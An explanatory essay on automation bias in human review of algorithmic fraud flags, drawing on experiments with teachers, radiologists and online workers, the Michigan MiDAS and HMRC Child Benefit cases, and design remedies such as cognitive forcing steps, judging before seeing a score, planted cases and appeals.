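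A bank that wanted to use such a system would first have to measure its own reviewers' errors. If their accuracy stayed steady over a shift, software that assumed rapid fatigue would take cases away from people who could still judge them.

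## Automation bias and the errors it is confused with

Automation bias is the tendency to follow a machine's output when available evidence shows it is wrong. In a clear case from the prescribing experiment, some medical students opened a page that contradicted a false warning, then followed the warning anyway. A reviewer who upholds a false alarm when nothing on the screen counts against it has made a different mistake, and trusting the software less would not prevent it.

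Automation bias takes two forms. In a commission error, a person acts on a machine's wrong signal despite evidence against it. In an omission error, a person fails to act because the machine gave no signal. *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms* (Green, 2022) uses these standard names.

Suppose the software recommends refusing the headphones order because the delivery and billing addresses differ, but the screen also lists four earlier, undisputed orders to the same delivery address. A reviewer who reads the list and still refuses the order makes a commission error. Now suppose an investigator opens a customer's account because the software highlighted a €900 transfer to a new recipient. The statement shows two more transfers to that recipient that the software did not highlight, and the investigator makes an omission error by not asking about them. A reviewer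 who receives one order at a time has fewer chances to make this error, because orders that the system doesn't flag never reach the queue.

Someone who makes a wrong decision after wrong advice might have made the same decision without it. When the prescribing software failed to warn about a dangerous medicine in a simple case, 79% of students missed the danger, but so did 46% of students who had no software. The missing warning can therefore account for only about 33 of the 79 percentage points. To measure automation bias, researchers need to know what people would have decided without the machine, or with the same advice from a person.

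### Complacency, anchoring, distrust and justified reliance

Complacency means checking a machine too little because it usually works. A reviewer who accepts 50 recommendations without opening any customer histories is complacent about all 50, even if 48 were right. A reviewer can also show automation bias without complacency, by reading the history carefully and then accepting the recommendation because they assume the software has more information. Software logs can show whether a reviewer opened the history, but not why they accepted the recommendation.

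Anchoring is the tendency for people's estimates to shift toward a number they have seen, whatever its source. If a reviewer puts the chance of fraud at 40% after seeing a score of 610, but at 25% after seeing a score of 510 with identical evidence, the score has influenced the estimate. A colleague's guess might have had the same effect. Researchers can separate anchoring from automation bias by keeping the number constant and changing only what reviewers are told about its source.

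People can also give a machine's output too little weight. In an experiment reported in *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence* (Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues, 2026), professional radiologists did not perform better on average when they saw an AI model's predictions. They underweighted the predictions and also treated them as independent of their own information, which is the same mistake as counting a mismatched address twice. Scepticism can help when the machine is wrong and hurt when it is right, as it did for the sceptical workers in the experiment by Beck and colleagues.

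Relying on a machine that is usually right can be the best policy, even though it guarantees some mistakes. Suppose a reviewer finds evidence that the system did not use and that is ten times as common in legitimate cases as in frauds. If 44% of the system's flags are right, this evidence lowers the chance of fraud to about 7%, and the reviewer should overturn the flag. If 97% are right, the chance of fraud is still about 76%, and given the merchant's costs, the reviewer should uphold the flag.

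About a quarter of the customers in that last group are innocent. An auditor who later opens their files will find favourable evidence that the reviewer saw and set aside, but the reviewer still weighed that evidence correctly. A single bad decision is therefore poor evidence of automation bias. To detect the bias, an organisation has to look at many decisions and know how reliable the flags were.

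### Errors in opposite directions

A reviewer who trusts flags too much harms innocent customers, like the buyer of the headphones. Alert fatigue has the opposite effect, because it leads reviewers to dismiss correct flags. For example, suppose the importer's supplier payments have set off the rule for large transfers a dozen times, all false alarms. A thief then takes over the account and sends €20,000 to a recipient the importer has never paid. The rule raises the same alert, but the reviewer glances at it, misses the evidence of fraud on the screen, and lets the transfer through.

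Automation bias can also let fraud through if the reviewer follows a low score instead of the flag. Suppose an order for two cameras has a low score of 140, but one of the merchant's own rules flags it because the delivery address appeared in a chargeback that morning. The score does not yet reflect the chargeback. A reviewer who sees the chargeback but approves the order because of the score has followed a machine against the evidence, just like the reviewer who refused the headphones.

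Distrust can have the same result as fatigue. A reviewer who thinks the fraud model is useless may read a correct flag carefully and still release the payment.

The table compares two imaginary reviewers who each review 1,000 flags, 150 of which are right. It is based on the merchant's cost estimates and the assumption that fraudulent and legitimate orders have the same average value.

| Reviewer | Right flags upheld | Wrong flags upheld | Accuracy | Cost, in average orders |
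|---|---|---|---|---|
| Upholds too readily | 140 | 400 | 59% | 350 |
| Dismisses too readily | 60 | 50 | 86% | 310 |

The two reviewers cost the merchant similar amounts, although their accuracy differs by 27 percentage points. Suppose a manager who has read about automation bias tells both to question the flags more. If the first reviewer now upholds 130 right flags and 250 wrong ones, the cost falls to 260. If the second upholds 40 right flags and 20 wrong ones, the cost rises to 346, even though accuracy rises slightly to 87%.

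### From cockpits to classrooms

Early research on automation bias concerned aircraft. In a 1999 flight-simulator experiment that Green cites, Linda Skitka and colleagues compared people who monitored instruments with and without a computer aid that was usually right. People with the aid missed events that it failed to announce, and followed its wrong recommendations even when reliable instruments contradicted them. Pilots made similar errors. In one simulator test, every pilot who received a false alert with an instruction to shut down an engine did so, although they insisted in interviews that they would only have reduced its power.

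Experienced air traffic controllers made omission errors in a 2005 simulation. They had a device that warned of possible conflicts between aircraft several minutes ahead. When the device failed near the end of the simulation, fewer of them noticed a conflict than when they had worked without it.

These experiments showed that trained people make both kinds of error. But most fraud flags are false alarms, while a cockpit warning is nearly always worth acting on, so fraud reviewers have much more practice than pilots at disagreeing with the system.

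*Why do experts miss AI's errors?* (Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos, 2026) isolates unusually well the effect of attributing a suggestion to AI. In the experiment, 1,339 Greek schoolteachers each graded a piece of student work that came with a suggested grade of 5 out of 10. The researchers told some teachers that a colleague had given the 5 and others that an AI system had. The screen also showed which of the student's five answers were correct. In the harsh version, four were correct, so the fair grade was 8. In the lenient version, only one was correct, so the fair grade was 2.

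The outcome was the distance between the teacher's grade and the fair one. A teacher who left the 5 unchanged would be 3 points off in either version.

| Suggested grade | Average distance, colleague's grade | Average distance, AI's grade | Effect of the AI label, adjusted (95% confidence interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Too harsh | 1.38 | 1.58 | +0.30 (0.10 to 0.50) |
| Too lenient | 1.93 | 1.81 | −0.11 (−0.63 to 0.41) |

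Teachers corrected an overly harsh grade less when they believed it came from an AI than when they believed it came from a colleague. The difference was 0.30 points, or 22% of the colleague group's average correction, after adjusting for the teachers' subjects, counties, experience and other characteristics. Without these adjustments, it was 0.20 points, or about 14%.

When the grade was too lenient, the label had no detectable effect. The confidence interval includes an effect as large as the one for harsh grades, so this result alone does not rule one out. But in a combined analysis, Goulas and colleagues found that the label's effect differed significantly between harsh and lenient grades.

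The extra deference to the AI closely fits the definition of automation bias because the evidence against the 5 was on the screen. But it was the smaller part of the error, since teachers were 1.38 points off even when the harsh grade came from a colleague. Anchoring on the 5 may explain much of that, but every teacher saw a suggested grade, so the experiment cannot show how they would have graded without one.

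Goulas and colleagues suggest that harshness made the AI look competent. They attribute about 73% of the label's effect to how teachers rated the grader's ability. However, the teachers gave those ratings after choosing a grade, so some may have been justifying their choice. They also rated the AI's ability below the colleague's in both versions, which seems inconsistent with the idea that they deferred to the AI because they thought it was more able.

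The label had a clear effect on teachers who were under 51, held a postgraduate degree or rated themselves highly with technology, but not on older, less qualified or less confident teachers. The estimates for some of these groups overlap, so Goulas and colleagues urge caution in comparing them. It would be premature for a fraud team to conclude that its youngest analysts need the most supervision.

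A harsh grade resembles a false alarm, and a lenient one resembles a low score on a fraudulent order. If the pattern carried over, telling reviewers that a recommendation came from AI would make them uphold more false alarms without making them approve more fraud. A bank could reasonably test this, but the pattern may not carry over, because each teacher graded only one exercise, without the pressure of a normal working day, and the checklist made the right answer much easier to find than it usually is in a fraud case.

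### Michigan's unemployment fraud cases

Between October 2013 and August 2015, Michigan's unemployment agency used a computer system called MiDAS to identify benefit fraud and assess penalties. The software followed logic trees, which are sequences of fixed rules, according to Justia's case summary of *Patti Cahoo v. SAS Institute, Inc* (2023). If a claimant did not return a questionnaire or chose certain multiple-choice answers, the software determined that the claimant had committed fraud.

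The software decided some cases alone and referred others to an investigator. After complaints from claimants' advocates and politicians, the agency reviewed both kinds of fraud finding. Michigan Talent Investment Agency's *Michigan's unemployment agency completes review of fraud determination cases* (2017) gives the final figures, which exclude 4,955 cases that claimants had already resolved through appeals.

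| Who made the original finding | Findings reviewed | Share reversed | Approximate number reversed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computer alone | 40,195 | 85% | 34,200 |
| Computer, then an investigator | 22,589 | 44% | 9,900 |

The better-known error rate of 93% comes from an earlier review of only some of the cases, which Michigan Public's *State review* (2016) reported.

The error rate was half as high in the cases investigators handled as in the automated ones, but the two groups of cases were different from the start. The Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's *UIA reviewing remaining cases of potential fraud identified by computer* (2017) describes the staff cases as ones that involved contact with the claimant. Someone who never saw the questionnaire could receive an automatic finding of fraud, while someone who answered it was probably more likely to reach an investigator. Some of the gap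 may therefore reflect which claimants replied rather than how well the investigators judged their cases.

The figures also leave out everyone whom investigators cleared, because the review covered only findings of fraud. It found that 44% of upheld flags were wrong, but measuring automation bias requires the share of wrong flags that investigators upheld. The published figure would be 44% whether they had correctly cleared another 30,000 claimants, catching about 75% of the wrong flags, or had cleared nobody and caught none.

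The agency said that in most of the reversed cases, people had received benefits they were not entitled to but had not intended fraud. Labeling these cases as fraud was still a serious error, because fraud carried a penalty.

The reasons for the reversals are more informative about investigators than the rate. Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's *Unemployment Insurance Agency making progress in reviewing insurance fraud determinations* (2017) breaks down 6,872 reversals of findings with staff involvement, from about halfway through that part of the review:

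- In 72%, the agency had averaged a claimant's wages over a whole quarter.
- In 15%, the agency contacted the claimant and obtained new information.
- In 7.5%, relevant information had arrived after the original decision.
- In 5%, there had been no overpayment, without which there can be no fraud.
- In the remaining 0.5%, an appeals body had sent the case back.

Averaging wages over a quarter could make an honest claimant look dishonest. A worker might earn $6,500 in the first six weeks of a 13-week quarter, lose the job and claim benefits for the other seven. The average is $500 a week, so the worker appears to have hidden earnings in every week of the claim. An investigator who looked up the employer's report would find the same quarterly total, which seems to confirm the flag.

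Few of these investigators can have ignored clear evidence in the file, because most worked from a misleading calculation that was the agency's own practice until the US Department of Labor disallowed it. A bold investigator could have objected that a quarterly total cannot show which weeks somebody worked, but this would have meant challenging the method instead of checking the case. The 5% of cases without an overpayment look more like a failure to check, though the figures don't show what the investigator could see at the time.

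### Travel data and Child Benefit

A British case from 2025 shows more clearly how a person can take part in every decision without correcting the machine's errors. HM Revenue & Customs (HMRC), the UK tax authority, pays Child Benefit to about 6.9 million families, who generally have to live in the UK to qualify. To find claimants who had moved abroad, the Home Office compared HMRC's records with airline passenger data and gave HMRC the names of people who appeared to have been away for at least 12 weeks.

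The National Audit Office report *HMRC’s use of travel data to tackle fraud and error* (2026) explains why these matches could be wrong. The data recorded an intention to fly, so a cancelled holiday could look like a departure. They covered only flights, so someone who flew out and came home by ferry could appear never to have returned. The same could happen to families in Northern Ireland who came home through Ireland and across the land border.

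Between August and October 2025, HMRC opened 23,794 enquiries and immediately suspended the payments. It told the National Audit Office that it did not use automated decision-making and that staff had to act manually before any payment stopped. In September 2026, HMRC's chief executive told Parliament's Treasury Committee that about 23,700 of the cases had closed (Marks, 2026). About 14,400 claimants, or 61%, were eligible. In Northern Ireland, 744 of 826 claimants, or 90%, were eligible.

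Much of the evidence against these flags was in HMRC's own records. In a pilot the year before, experienced staff first checked the Pay As You Earn (PAYE) system, which HMRC uses to collect tax from wages, for signs of continuing UK employment. This check removed 12% of matches before anyone lost a payment. For the larger exercise, HMRC had to use temporary staff. It judged the check too complicated for them and moved it to the end of the process. After calls from claimants increased in October, HMRC trained the new staff to do a simpler version. By mid-November it had automatically reinstated 5,327 payments.

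That is about 37% of all the claimants whom HMRC eventually found eligible. HMRC therefore had access to a database with evidence against more than a third of the wrong flags, but the procedure no longer required staff to check it before suspending a payment. This is a failure of oversight but not a clear case of automation bias, because the people who made the decisions did not have the evidence that was available to HMRC.

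Some cases come closer to automation bias. HMRC opened enquiries into claims for children born after the parent's supposed time abroad. Child Benefit claims include the child's date of birth, so a reviewer could have spotted the problem by comparing it with the travel dates. The National Audit Office does not say how many such cases there were or whether staff saw both dates together.

The final outcomes are not perfectly reliable either. HMRC let claimants confirm their eligibility by telephone without documents, which probably let some ineligible people through. It also ended payments to people who didn't reply, some of whom may have been eligible. The number of claimants HMRC classed as ineligible fell from about 9,600 to 9,300 between March and July 2026 as it reconsidered disputed cases.

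Of the matches it investigated, HMRC confirmed 54% as ineligible in the pilot and 38% in the larger exercise. This difference does not isolate the effect of the PAYE check, because the period covered by the travel data also grew from 12 months to five years. HMRC had not planned that change and noticed it only after the larger exercise had begun.

### "A human will check"

Rigissa Megalokonomou, one of the researchers who ran the teacher experiment, describes the standard reassurance about AI as "don't worry, a human will check the AI's work", according to Monash Business School's *AI blind spot*. Applied to fraud, the argument is that a human reviews every flag, so the machine's errors will be caught. It can only cover false alarms, since nobody reviews the frauds that the system fails to flag. For those false alarms, it depends on four premises:

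- The reviewer has independent evidence about the case.
- The reviewer has time to examine it.
- The reviewer has the authority to overturn the flag.
- The reviewer has a reason to disagree with the machine.

All four premises have to hold for the same case. If each held for 80% of wrong flags and they were independent, all four would hold for only 41% (0.8⁴). They are probably related, because an understaffed team is short of both time and evidence, so the true figure could be higher, but it could not exceed the share for the premise that holds least often.

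Independent evidence was the main thing missing in Michigan and at HMRC. Online merchants have a milder version of the problem because their reviewers and fraud models use much the same data. The premise is most plausible when reviewers have to find out something new, for instance by phoning the customer. In Agarwal and colleagues' study, contextual information improved radiologists' performance, but AI predictions alone did not.

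Whether reviewers have enough time depends mostly on the kind of payment. Nobody can investigate a euro transfer in the ten seconds before it arrives, while a benefit agency can usually wait weeks for a document. But extra time only protects the customer if the payment continues during the review. HMRC stopped payments first, so a slow and careful review left people without the money for longer.

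Authority is easier to arrange, and most reviewers formally have it, though Uber could not persuade an Amsterdam appeal court that its reviewers' role was more than symbolic. Reviewers with authority can add errors as well as remove them. Green points out that officials in most high-stakes settings can already overrule algorithms and often do so badly. In several parts of the United States, judges frequently rejected an algorithm's recommendation to release a defendant before trial, which increased the number of people in jail.

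The assumption that reviewers have a reason to disagree with a flag may be the one least likely to hold in a fraud team. Reviewers are more likely to hear about the frauds they release than about the genuine customers they refuse, so upholding a doubtful flag is safer for them. Managers can reinforce this preference through what they choose to measure. HMRC, for example, tracked ineligible claims and losses prevented, but had no direct measure or target for how claimants experienced the process. But reviewers who know that most flags are false have a good reason to disagree, and the merchant's analysts approved most of the orders they saw.

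Even if all four premises are true, the conclusion doesn't follow. The teachers had a list of right and wrong answers, no queue to clear, full authority over the grade they entered and a professional reason to grade fairly. On average, they still left a large part of the error uncorrected. The conclusion also requires that reviewers will correct the errors they are able to correct, and automation bias is one of the main reasons to doubt that they will.

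Green makes a broader case against relying on human review. He examined 41 policies on human oversight of government algorithms, including laws, proposals and guidance documents, and concluded that most research contradicts their central assumption that people can oversee algorithms effectively. People struggle to tell good algorithmic advice from bad, and explanations can increase their trust in advice that is wrong. He also argues that these policies do harm, because promising human review makes a flawed system look safe and shifts blame from the agency's leaders to its front-line staff. He would require an agency to justify both the algorithm and the proposed oversight in writing, with evidence that the oversight works, and to win public approval before using either.

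The HMRC case supports his emphasis on the institution. An internal audit found that no senior official was responsible for the exercise and that staff had dropped the PAYE check without a formal assessment of the risk. A more sceptical reviewer could have kept some families from losing payments but could not have restored the check for everyone.

The best reply to Green starts with a study he cites himself. De-Arteaga and colleagues (2020) found that child-welfare staff in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, overrode many of the errors in a risk score that helped them decide which reports of abuse or neglect to investigate. These staff also knew what the caller had alleged, which the score did not include. Much of Green's other evidence concerns predictions, such as whether a defendant will be arrested again, which reviewers cannot check when they make their decision. Fraud reviewers are judging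 a past event, and can often find out with a phone call whether the cardholder authorised the payment.

Green's view of overrides also suits recommendations better than flags. He argues that if people need to overrule an algorithm often, the agency should improve it or stop using it. A fraud flag can be useful even if people overrule it most of the time. The merchant's analysts could clear 85 of every 100 orders in the review band and still do valuable work on the other 15. Without reviewers, the merchant would have to approve or refuse all 100 automatically.

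This reply shows only that reviewers can catch errors when they have good independent evidence, which is not enough to support the general reassurance. Green, for his part, does not want to abolish human review. The remaining disagreement is about what an organisation should do before anyone has measured its reviewers. Green would keep the system out of use until then, which is costly for a bank that is losing money to fraud every day. His rule makes more sense for a benefit agency, where a family can lose its income while the agency finds out how well its reviewers perform.

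## Design changes meant to make reviewers check

Reviewers can neglect evidence in front of them, as the Greek teachers did, so researchers and designers have proposed several changes to screens and procedures to make reviewers use it. Hardly any of the experiments on these changes involve fraud, but some involve lending, which is fairly similar.

### Making people think before they accept advice

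A cognitive forcing step interrupts people before they accept a recommendation, to make them think about the case themselves. Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, tested three such steps with 199 online workers. The workers looked at pictures of meals and had to replace the ingredient highest in carbohydrates. A simulated AI identified that ingredient correctly in three quarters of the pictures. Some workers saw its suggestion and an explanation immediately. Others had to give their own answer first, wait 30 seconds, or click a button to see the suggestion.

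| | No AI | Advice shown immediately | Advice after a forcing step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Found the right ingredient, all pictures | 42% | 56% | 57% |
| Found the right ingredient when the AI was wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |
| Followed the AI when it was wrong | n/a | 64% | 48% |

When the AI was wrong, the forcing steps more than tripled the share of correct answers, but people without AI still did much better. Overall accuracy barely changed. Judging from the averages, when the AI was right, workers found the right ingredient about 67% of the time with a forcing step and 72% without one, so the steps probably also made people reject some good advice. The three steps did not differ significantly.

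People disliked forcing steps less than the paper's abstract suggests. They rated designs with these steps as more complex (2.95 out of 5, against 2.64), but the small drops in trust and in willingness to use the system could be due to chance. The people who trusted and liked the system most tended to do worst when it was wrong, which is a more useful warning for managers.

More recent results are mixed. *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues, 2026) extended the idea to writing with AI in an experiment with 214 people. Before judging the AI's draft, one group answered questions about the assumptions behind its plan, a second answered questions about what would happen if a key step changed, a third answered both sets, and a fourth answered neither. The questions about assumptions reduced overreliance most, without increasing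 cognitive load, while asking both sets may not have helped and may even have been harmful. Participants nevertheless thought the "what if" questions were more helpful.

*AI Watchdog* (2026) cites an experiment with 373 participants in which three forcing steps failed to reduce bias from AI recommendations in psychiatric decisions about the risk of violence. *Who Does What?* (2026), a paper on the roles people give language models in decisions, notes that some studies found forcing steps made automation bias worse. A fraud team therefore needs to test the step it plans to use rather than assume it will help.

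### Recording a judgement before the score appears

If a reviewer has to choose an answer before seeing the fraud score, the score can't influence that first answer. The reviewer can then look at the score and revise.

In *Who Goes First?*, Fogliato, Chappidi and colleagues (2022) had 19 veterinary radiologists check 40 X-rays of dogs for 33 possible findings. Eleven saw the AI's output together with the X-ray, and eight had to record their own diagnoses first. The first group reported 71% of the findings that the AI flagged, compared with 65% for the second. On the findings with the most reliable answers, judging first raised accuracy from 62% to 66% when the AI was wrong but lowered it from 96% to 94% when the AI was right. The AI was more accurate than either group, so judging first brought no overall gain.

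After seeing the AI's output, the eight radiologists who had judged first revised only 70 of 10,560 diagnoses, about 5% of those on which they had disagreed with the AI. Fraud reviewers might likewise pay little attention to a score that arrives after they have decided, even when it is right. A score that agrees with them may also reassure them too much. Bashkirova and Krpan (2024), in *Confirmation bias in AI-assisted decision-making*, found that psychologists trusted AI recommendations more when these matched their own judgement.

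The extra step did not measurably slow the radiologists, since both groups averaged about 190 seconds per image. However, individual speeds varied so much that a small delay would have been hard to detect. At the online merchant, analysts took roughly six seconds longer per order without the score, excluding the time added for escalations. If judging first also added six seconds per order, reviewing 1,000 orders would take about 1.7 hours longer.

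A randomised trial at a Colombian bank also found only a small increase in review time. In *The Information and Agency Effects of Scores* (Paravisini and Schoar, 2012), credit committees at eight branches judged some loan applications without a score, some with a score from the start, and some by recording an interim decision before the score appeared. Without a score, committees took 4.7 minutes on average and reached a decision on 89% of applications. Showing the score from the start added 0.6 minutes and raised the share decided by 3.3 percentage points. Recording an interim decision first took slightly longer than seeing the score from the start, but that difference could be due to chance.

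When committees recorded an interim decision, three quarters of the increase in decided applications came before anyone had seen the score. Paravisini and Schoar think that loan officers, who had met the applicants, shared more of what they knew because the score was about to become public. A fraud reviewer working alone has no colleagues to inform, but may prepare more carefully if the record will show the first answer beside the score. They may also try to guess the score, which would defeat the purpose. The trial does not show that judging first helps people catch wrong scores, because it measured how many decisions committees reached and found no detectable change in default rates.

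Fraud reviewers could also get around this remedy by clicking any answer to reveal the score. To catch this, a manager could look for first answers given within two or three seconds, or for a reviewer who always starts with "approve".

### Requiring a look at the evidence

A screen can keep its answer buttons inactive until the reviewer has opened the customer's earlier orders. This makes reviewers open the orders, but they may still follow a flag that the orders contradict. Nearly half of the medical students followed a false alert after opening the page that contradicted it.

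A delay before the answer buttons become active is harder to absorb when a team has little spare time. Adding ten seconds to a 40-second review would use up all the spare time of a team that was busy 80% of the time. Some reviewers would open the page and just wait for the buttons, so the system would record a check they hadn't made.

Making the check easier may work better than making it compulsory. *AI Watchdog* describes five experiments with 731 people, in which explanations reduced overreliance only when checking the AI's answer took less effort than solving the problem independently. To make the headphones order easier to check, the main screen could show the four earlier orders to the same address. A compulsory step makes more sense for a check that is slow but often decisive, such as calling the customer before closing an account.

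### Showing evidence for and against

A screen could list the facts that suggest fraud beside those that suggest a legitimate order, without giving a verdict. The reviewer would have to weigh them, and a one-sided summary would be harder to write. Ghosh and colleagues found that questions about assumptions work better than "what if" questions, which gives this idea some indirect support.

The main risk is that reviewers count the facts instead of weighing them. Suppose the merchant's software flags an order because of a mismatched address, which is twice as common among frauds, and a new device, which is 1.5 times as common. Against these is one fact, a run of undisputed orders to the same address, which is ten times as common among legitimate orders. If the three facts are unrelated, the reviewer can multiply the odds:

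0.15 / 0.85 × 2 × 1.5 × 1/10 ≈ 0.053

The chance of fraud here is 5%, well below the 21% at which refusal becomes cheaper, even though twice as many facts suggest fraud as suggest the opposite. A useful display would therefore show how strongly each fact has pointed toward or away from fraud in past cases.

New customers are harder to treat fairly this way. A student's first card has no history to put in the "against" column, and an empty column can look like evidence of guilt. The display should distinguish "nothing reassuring found" from "no history to search". Reading both columns also takes time, perhaps as much as the 14 to 16 seconds that two of the explanation tools slowed the merchant's analysts by.

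### When the machine's reasons contradict each other

The evidence for showing reasons is better in lending. *The Power of Disagreement* (Wang, Zhang and Lu, 2025) describes a field experiment in which people and an algorithm evaluated loan applications together. The people had either limited or rich information, and either saw the algorithm's reasons or did not. In all four combinations, the joint decisions were better than those of people or the algorithm alone, according to the journal editors' *Introduction to the Special Issue on the Human-Algorithm Connection*.

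The algorithm was already accurate, so the gains came from a fairly small number of overrides. Lu told ASU News, in *Keeping tabs on the algorithm*, that showing evaluators the algorithm's reasons did not substantially change how often they disagreed with it, but made their overrides more selective and effective. Evaluators were most likely to correct a mistake when the algorithm's reasons seemed inconsistent, which Wang and colleagues call self-contradiction. Too much disagreement made decisions worse. The joint decisions rejected fewer borrowers who would have repaid, without significantly increasing risky approvals.

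In fraud review, a contradiction might be a recommendation to refuse an order when five of the six listed facts suggest a genuine customer. The merchant's analysts had explanations in red and green that could have revealed such contradictions, but these did not detectably improve their decisions.

The difference may come from the cases. Every order in the merchant's experiments scored between 500 and 617, so a mixture of red and green was probably normal and gave little indication of whether the score was wrong. The analysts also saw a score without a recommendation, which gave them less to contradict. When an algorithm firmly rejects a borrower but lists mostly good points, the mismatch is a much clearer warning.

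The amount of information reviewers have also matters. *1 + 1 > 2?* reports a related field experiment at a large Asian microloan company, where evaluators did not improve on the machine's decisions when they had only explanations or only a large amount of information. When they had both, they reduced the default rate below the machine's. They linked facts they had just noticed to others they had overlooked, which sometimes led them to correct the machine. The merchant's analysts had fewer chances to do this because they worked from much the same data as the model.

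Chance is also a possible explanation. The merchant's second experiment was small enough to miss a benefit that came from a few well-chosen overrides.

A contradiction can also mislead reviewers. *The Duet of Representations and How Explanations Exacerbate It* (Wan, Belo and colleagues, 2024) argues that an explanation can draw people's attention to the one fact that conflicts with their beliefs and away from other relevant facts. Before adding a warning about contradictions, a bank could check in its past cases whether the model was wrong more often when its reasons conflicted.

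A simpler option is to tell reviewers which facts the model uses. The special issue's editors describe three experiments by Balakrishnan and colleagues in which people tended to give an algorithm the same weight whether or not they had useful information of their own. Knowing what the algorithm considered helped them decide when to depart from it. In the two-camera example, a note that the score did not include that morning's chargebacks would have given the reviewer good reason not to trust the low score.

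Analysts' opinions may not show which explanations are useful. In *Preference for Explainable AI*, Chan (2026) found that people acting as lenders undervalued explanations that improved their accuracy, whereas the merchant's analysts had overvalued the explanations they received.

### Planted cases and feedback

Planted cases can give reviewers practice as well as measure their performance. A reviewer who sees a real fraud only once every two weeks can review several planted ones in that time and learn immediately which they missed. Airport security does this with software that inserts images of weapons into X-rays of real bags. Practice may become more important as the fraud model improves. Dell'Acqua's *Falling Asleep at the Wheel* uses a formal model to show that better AI gives people less reason to stay attentive, so a very good system can produce worse joint results than a weaker one.

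But planted frauds make fraud look more common than it is. Suppose one flag in 600 is fraud and a team plants 30 frauds among every 600 flags, so that about 5% of the queue is fraudulent. In this queue, a case with a pattern ten times as common among frauds as among legitimate cases would have a 34% chance of being fraud, high enough to justify refusal given the merchant's costs. Among the flags that weren't planted, the chance is under 2%. A reviewer who adjusted to the queue's apparent fraud rate would therefore start refusing genuine customers.

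To avoid this, a supervisor could tell reviewers the true rate and base feedback on whether they found the important evidence, whatever they decided. Planting legitimate cases with misleading signs of fraud would also give reviewers practice in clearing flags. Adding 30 cases to every 600 increases the workload by 5%. A team with time to spare could manage this, but a team already busy 95% of the time would reach its limit.

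What people learn depends on the feedback they get. The editors' introduction describes a system for classifying messages on cybersecurity forums, in which people and software gave each other feedback over eight rounds and both improved. In another study it covers, giving managers feedback on their own hiring decisions raised the share who delegated to an algorithm from 34% to 50%. Reviewers who hear only about their own mistakes may likewise start trusting the fraud score more, so feedback should include the machine's mistakes. In *Warning people about the risk of AI error*, Vicente and Matute found that, in a medical setting, emphasising an AI's risk of error protected people from its biases better than emphasising its accuracy.

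### Mixing in cases the system did not flag

Reviewers know that the software flagged every case in their queue as suspicious. If the queue also includes some unflagged cases, and these aren't marked, reviewers can infer less from a case being there.

In the veterinary experiment, the AI marked a finding with a red triangle if it was at least 60% confident. Radiologists who saw the AI's output from the start reported 20% of the findings just below that threshold and 48% of those just above it. Those who made their own judgment first reported 25% and 40%. The AI's confidence was nearly the same on both sides of the threshold, so the triangle probably explains much of the first group's larger jump.

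Reviewers will rarely find missed fraud in unflagged cases. In the earlier example of a million payments, the system missed 200 frauds among about 989,000 unflagged payments. At 40 seconds per payment, reviewers would need about 55 hours to find one. Cases from just below the threshold should yield more missed fraud, but they would not be a fair sample of everything the system let through.

Adding unflagged orders to the review queue also requires hiding the score, since a score of 210 would reveal that an order was unflagged. Reviewers will wrongly refuse some of these orders, which would otherwise have gone through. A merchant could avoid that harm by using completed orders and treating a "refuse" as a reason to investigate further. If one case in 20 is unflagged, the workload rises by about 5%.

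Mixing unflagged cases into the queue makes fraud rarer there, which could make reviewers less watchful. A team could also plant frauds to keep the share of fraud about the same, though both changes would take time.

### Whether a second reviewer is really independent

A second review helps most when the two people make different mistakes. Suppose each reviewer upholds 40% of wrong flags. The chance that both uphold the same wrong flag is

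e² + ρ × e × (1 − e)

where e is 40% and ρ is the correlation between their errors. If the errors are unrelated, both reviewers uphold 16% of wrong flags. With a correlation of 0.5, the figure is 28%. If they always make the same mistakes, it stays at 40%, and the second review achieves nothing.

Two people who see the same score probably do not judge independently. In the veterinary experiment, radiologists agreed more when they saw the AI's output from the start (0.55 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is complete agreement) than when they judged first (0.49), but they were only slightly more accurate (91% against 90%). The difference in agreement is small and comes from only 19 people. The merchant's first experiment showed the opposite, but on very few shared orders.

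A company could test this with past cases in which the score was wrong. It would need pairs of reviewers in which both, one or neither can see the score. If two reviewers each uphold 40% of 200 wrong flags and their errors are unrelated, they should uphold about 32 of the same flags. If they uphold 60 of the same flags when both can see the score and 45 when neither can, the score probably explains the extra 15. The other 13 above the expected 32 could come from cases that are hard for everyone.

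Choosing the second reviewer carefully can also help. De-Arteaga, Chouldechova and Dubrawski (2022), in *Doubting AI Predictions*, propose predicting which experts are likely to disagree with an algorithm's assessment and asking one of them for a second opinion. *Joint Lending Not Borrowing*, a study of 114 loan officers, found that decisions improved when evaluators worked in pairs, especially pairs of different castes. This suggests that different backgrounds can help, although people who decide together do not give independent opinions.

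The value of a second review depends on the rule for combining the answers as well as on the reviewers' independence. With the score visible, the merchant's analysts refused 102 legitimate orders and 68 frauds per 1,000. Suppose a second reviewer with the same error rates checks all 170 refusals, and the merchant refuses an order only if both reviewers agree. If their errors are unrelated, the merchant would refuse about 12 of the legitimate orders and 31 of the frauds. By the merchant's costs, the 90 customers saved are worth 72 average orders, but the 37 released frauds cost 111, so the extra review would leave the merchant worse off. In practice, both reviewers would recognise the obvious frauds, so the loss would probably be smaller.

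Sending the 127 disagreements to a senior analyst would avoid releasing those frauds but take about 21 hours. If the senior analyst is always right and costs $10 a case, the extra review is worth the money for $100 orders ($1,270 to save $7,200) but not for $15 ones.

### Automating the decision and allowing appeals

All these remedies take reviewers' time, some of which might be better spent improving the system. If a check is routine enough for a screen to require it of every reviewer, software can often do it instead. An automatic check of PAYE records before HMRC suspended any Child Benefit payments would have helped families more than a screen that required temporary staff to open those records.

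A company could address the remaining mistakes by letting the software decide and giving customers a quick way to appeal. A genuine customer has information that the model and the reviewer lack, and has a reason to provide it. The table uses the merchant's cost estimates to compare the options for 100 orders in its review band. It leaves out staff time and assumes that fraudulent and legitimate orders have the same average value, that no thief wins an appeal, and that the few orders analysts escalate are decided correctly.

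| What the merchant does | Genuine customers refused at first | Frauds that go through | Cost, in average orders |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approves every order | 0 | 15 | 45 |
| Has analysts review with the score | 10.2 | 7.6 | 31 |
| Refuses every order, no appeals | 85 | 0 | 68 |
| Refuses every order, half of genuine customers win an appeal | 85 | 0 | 34 |
| Refuses every order, 80% of genuine customers win an appeal | 85 | 0 | 14 |

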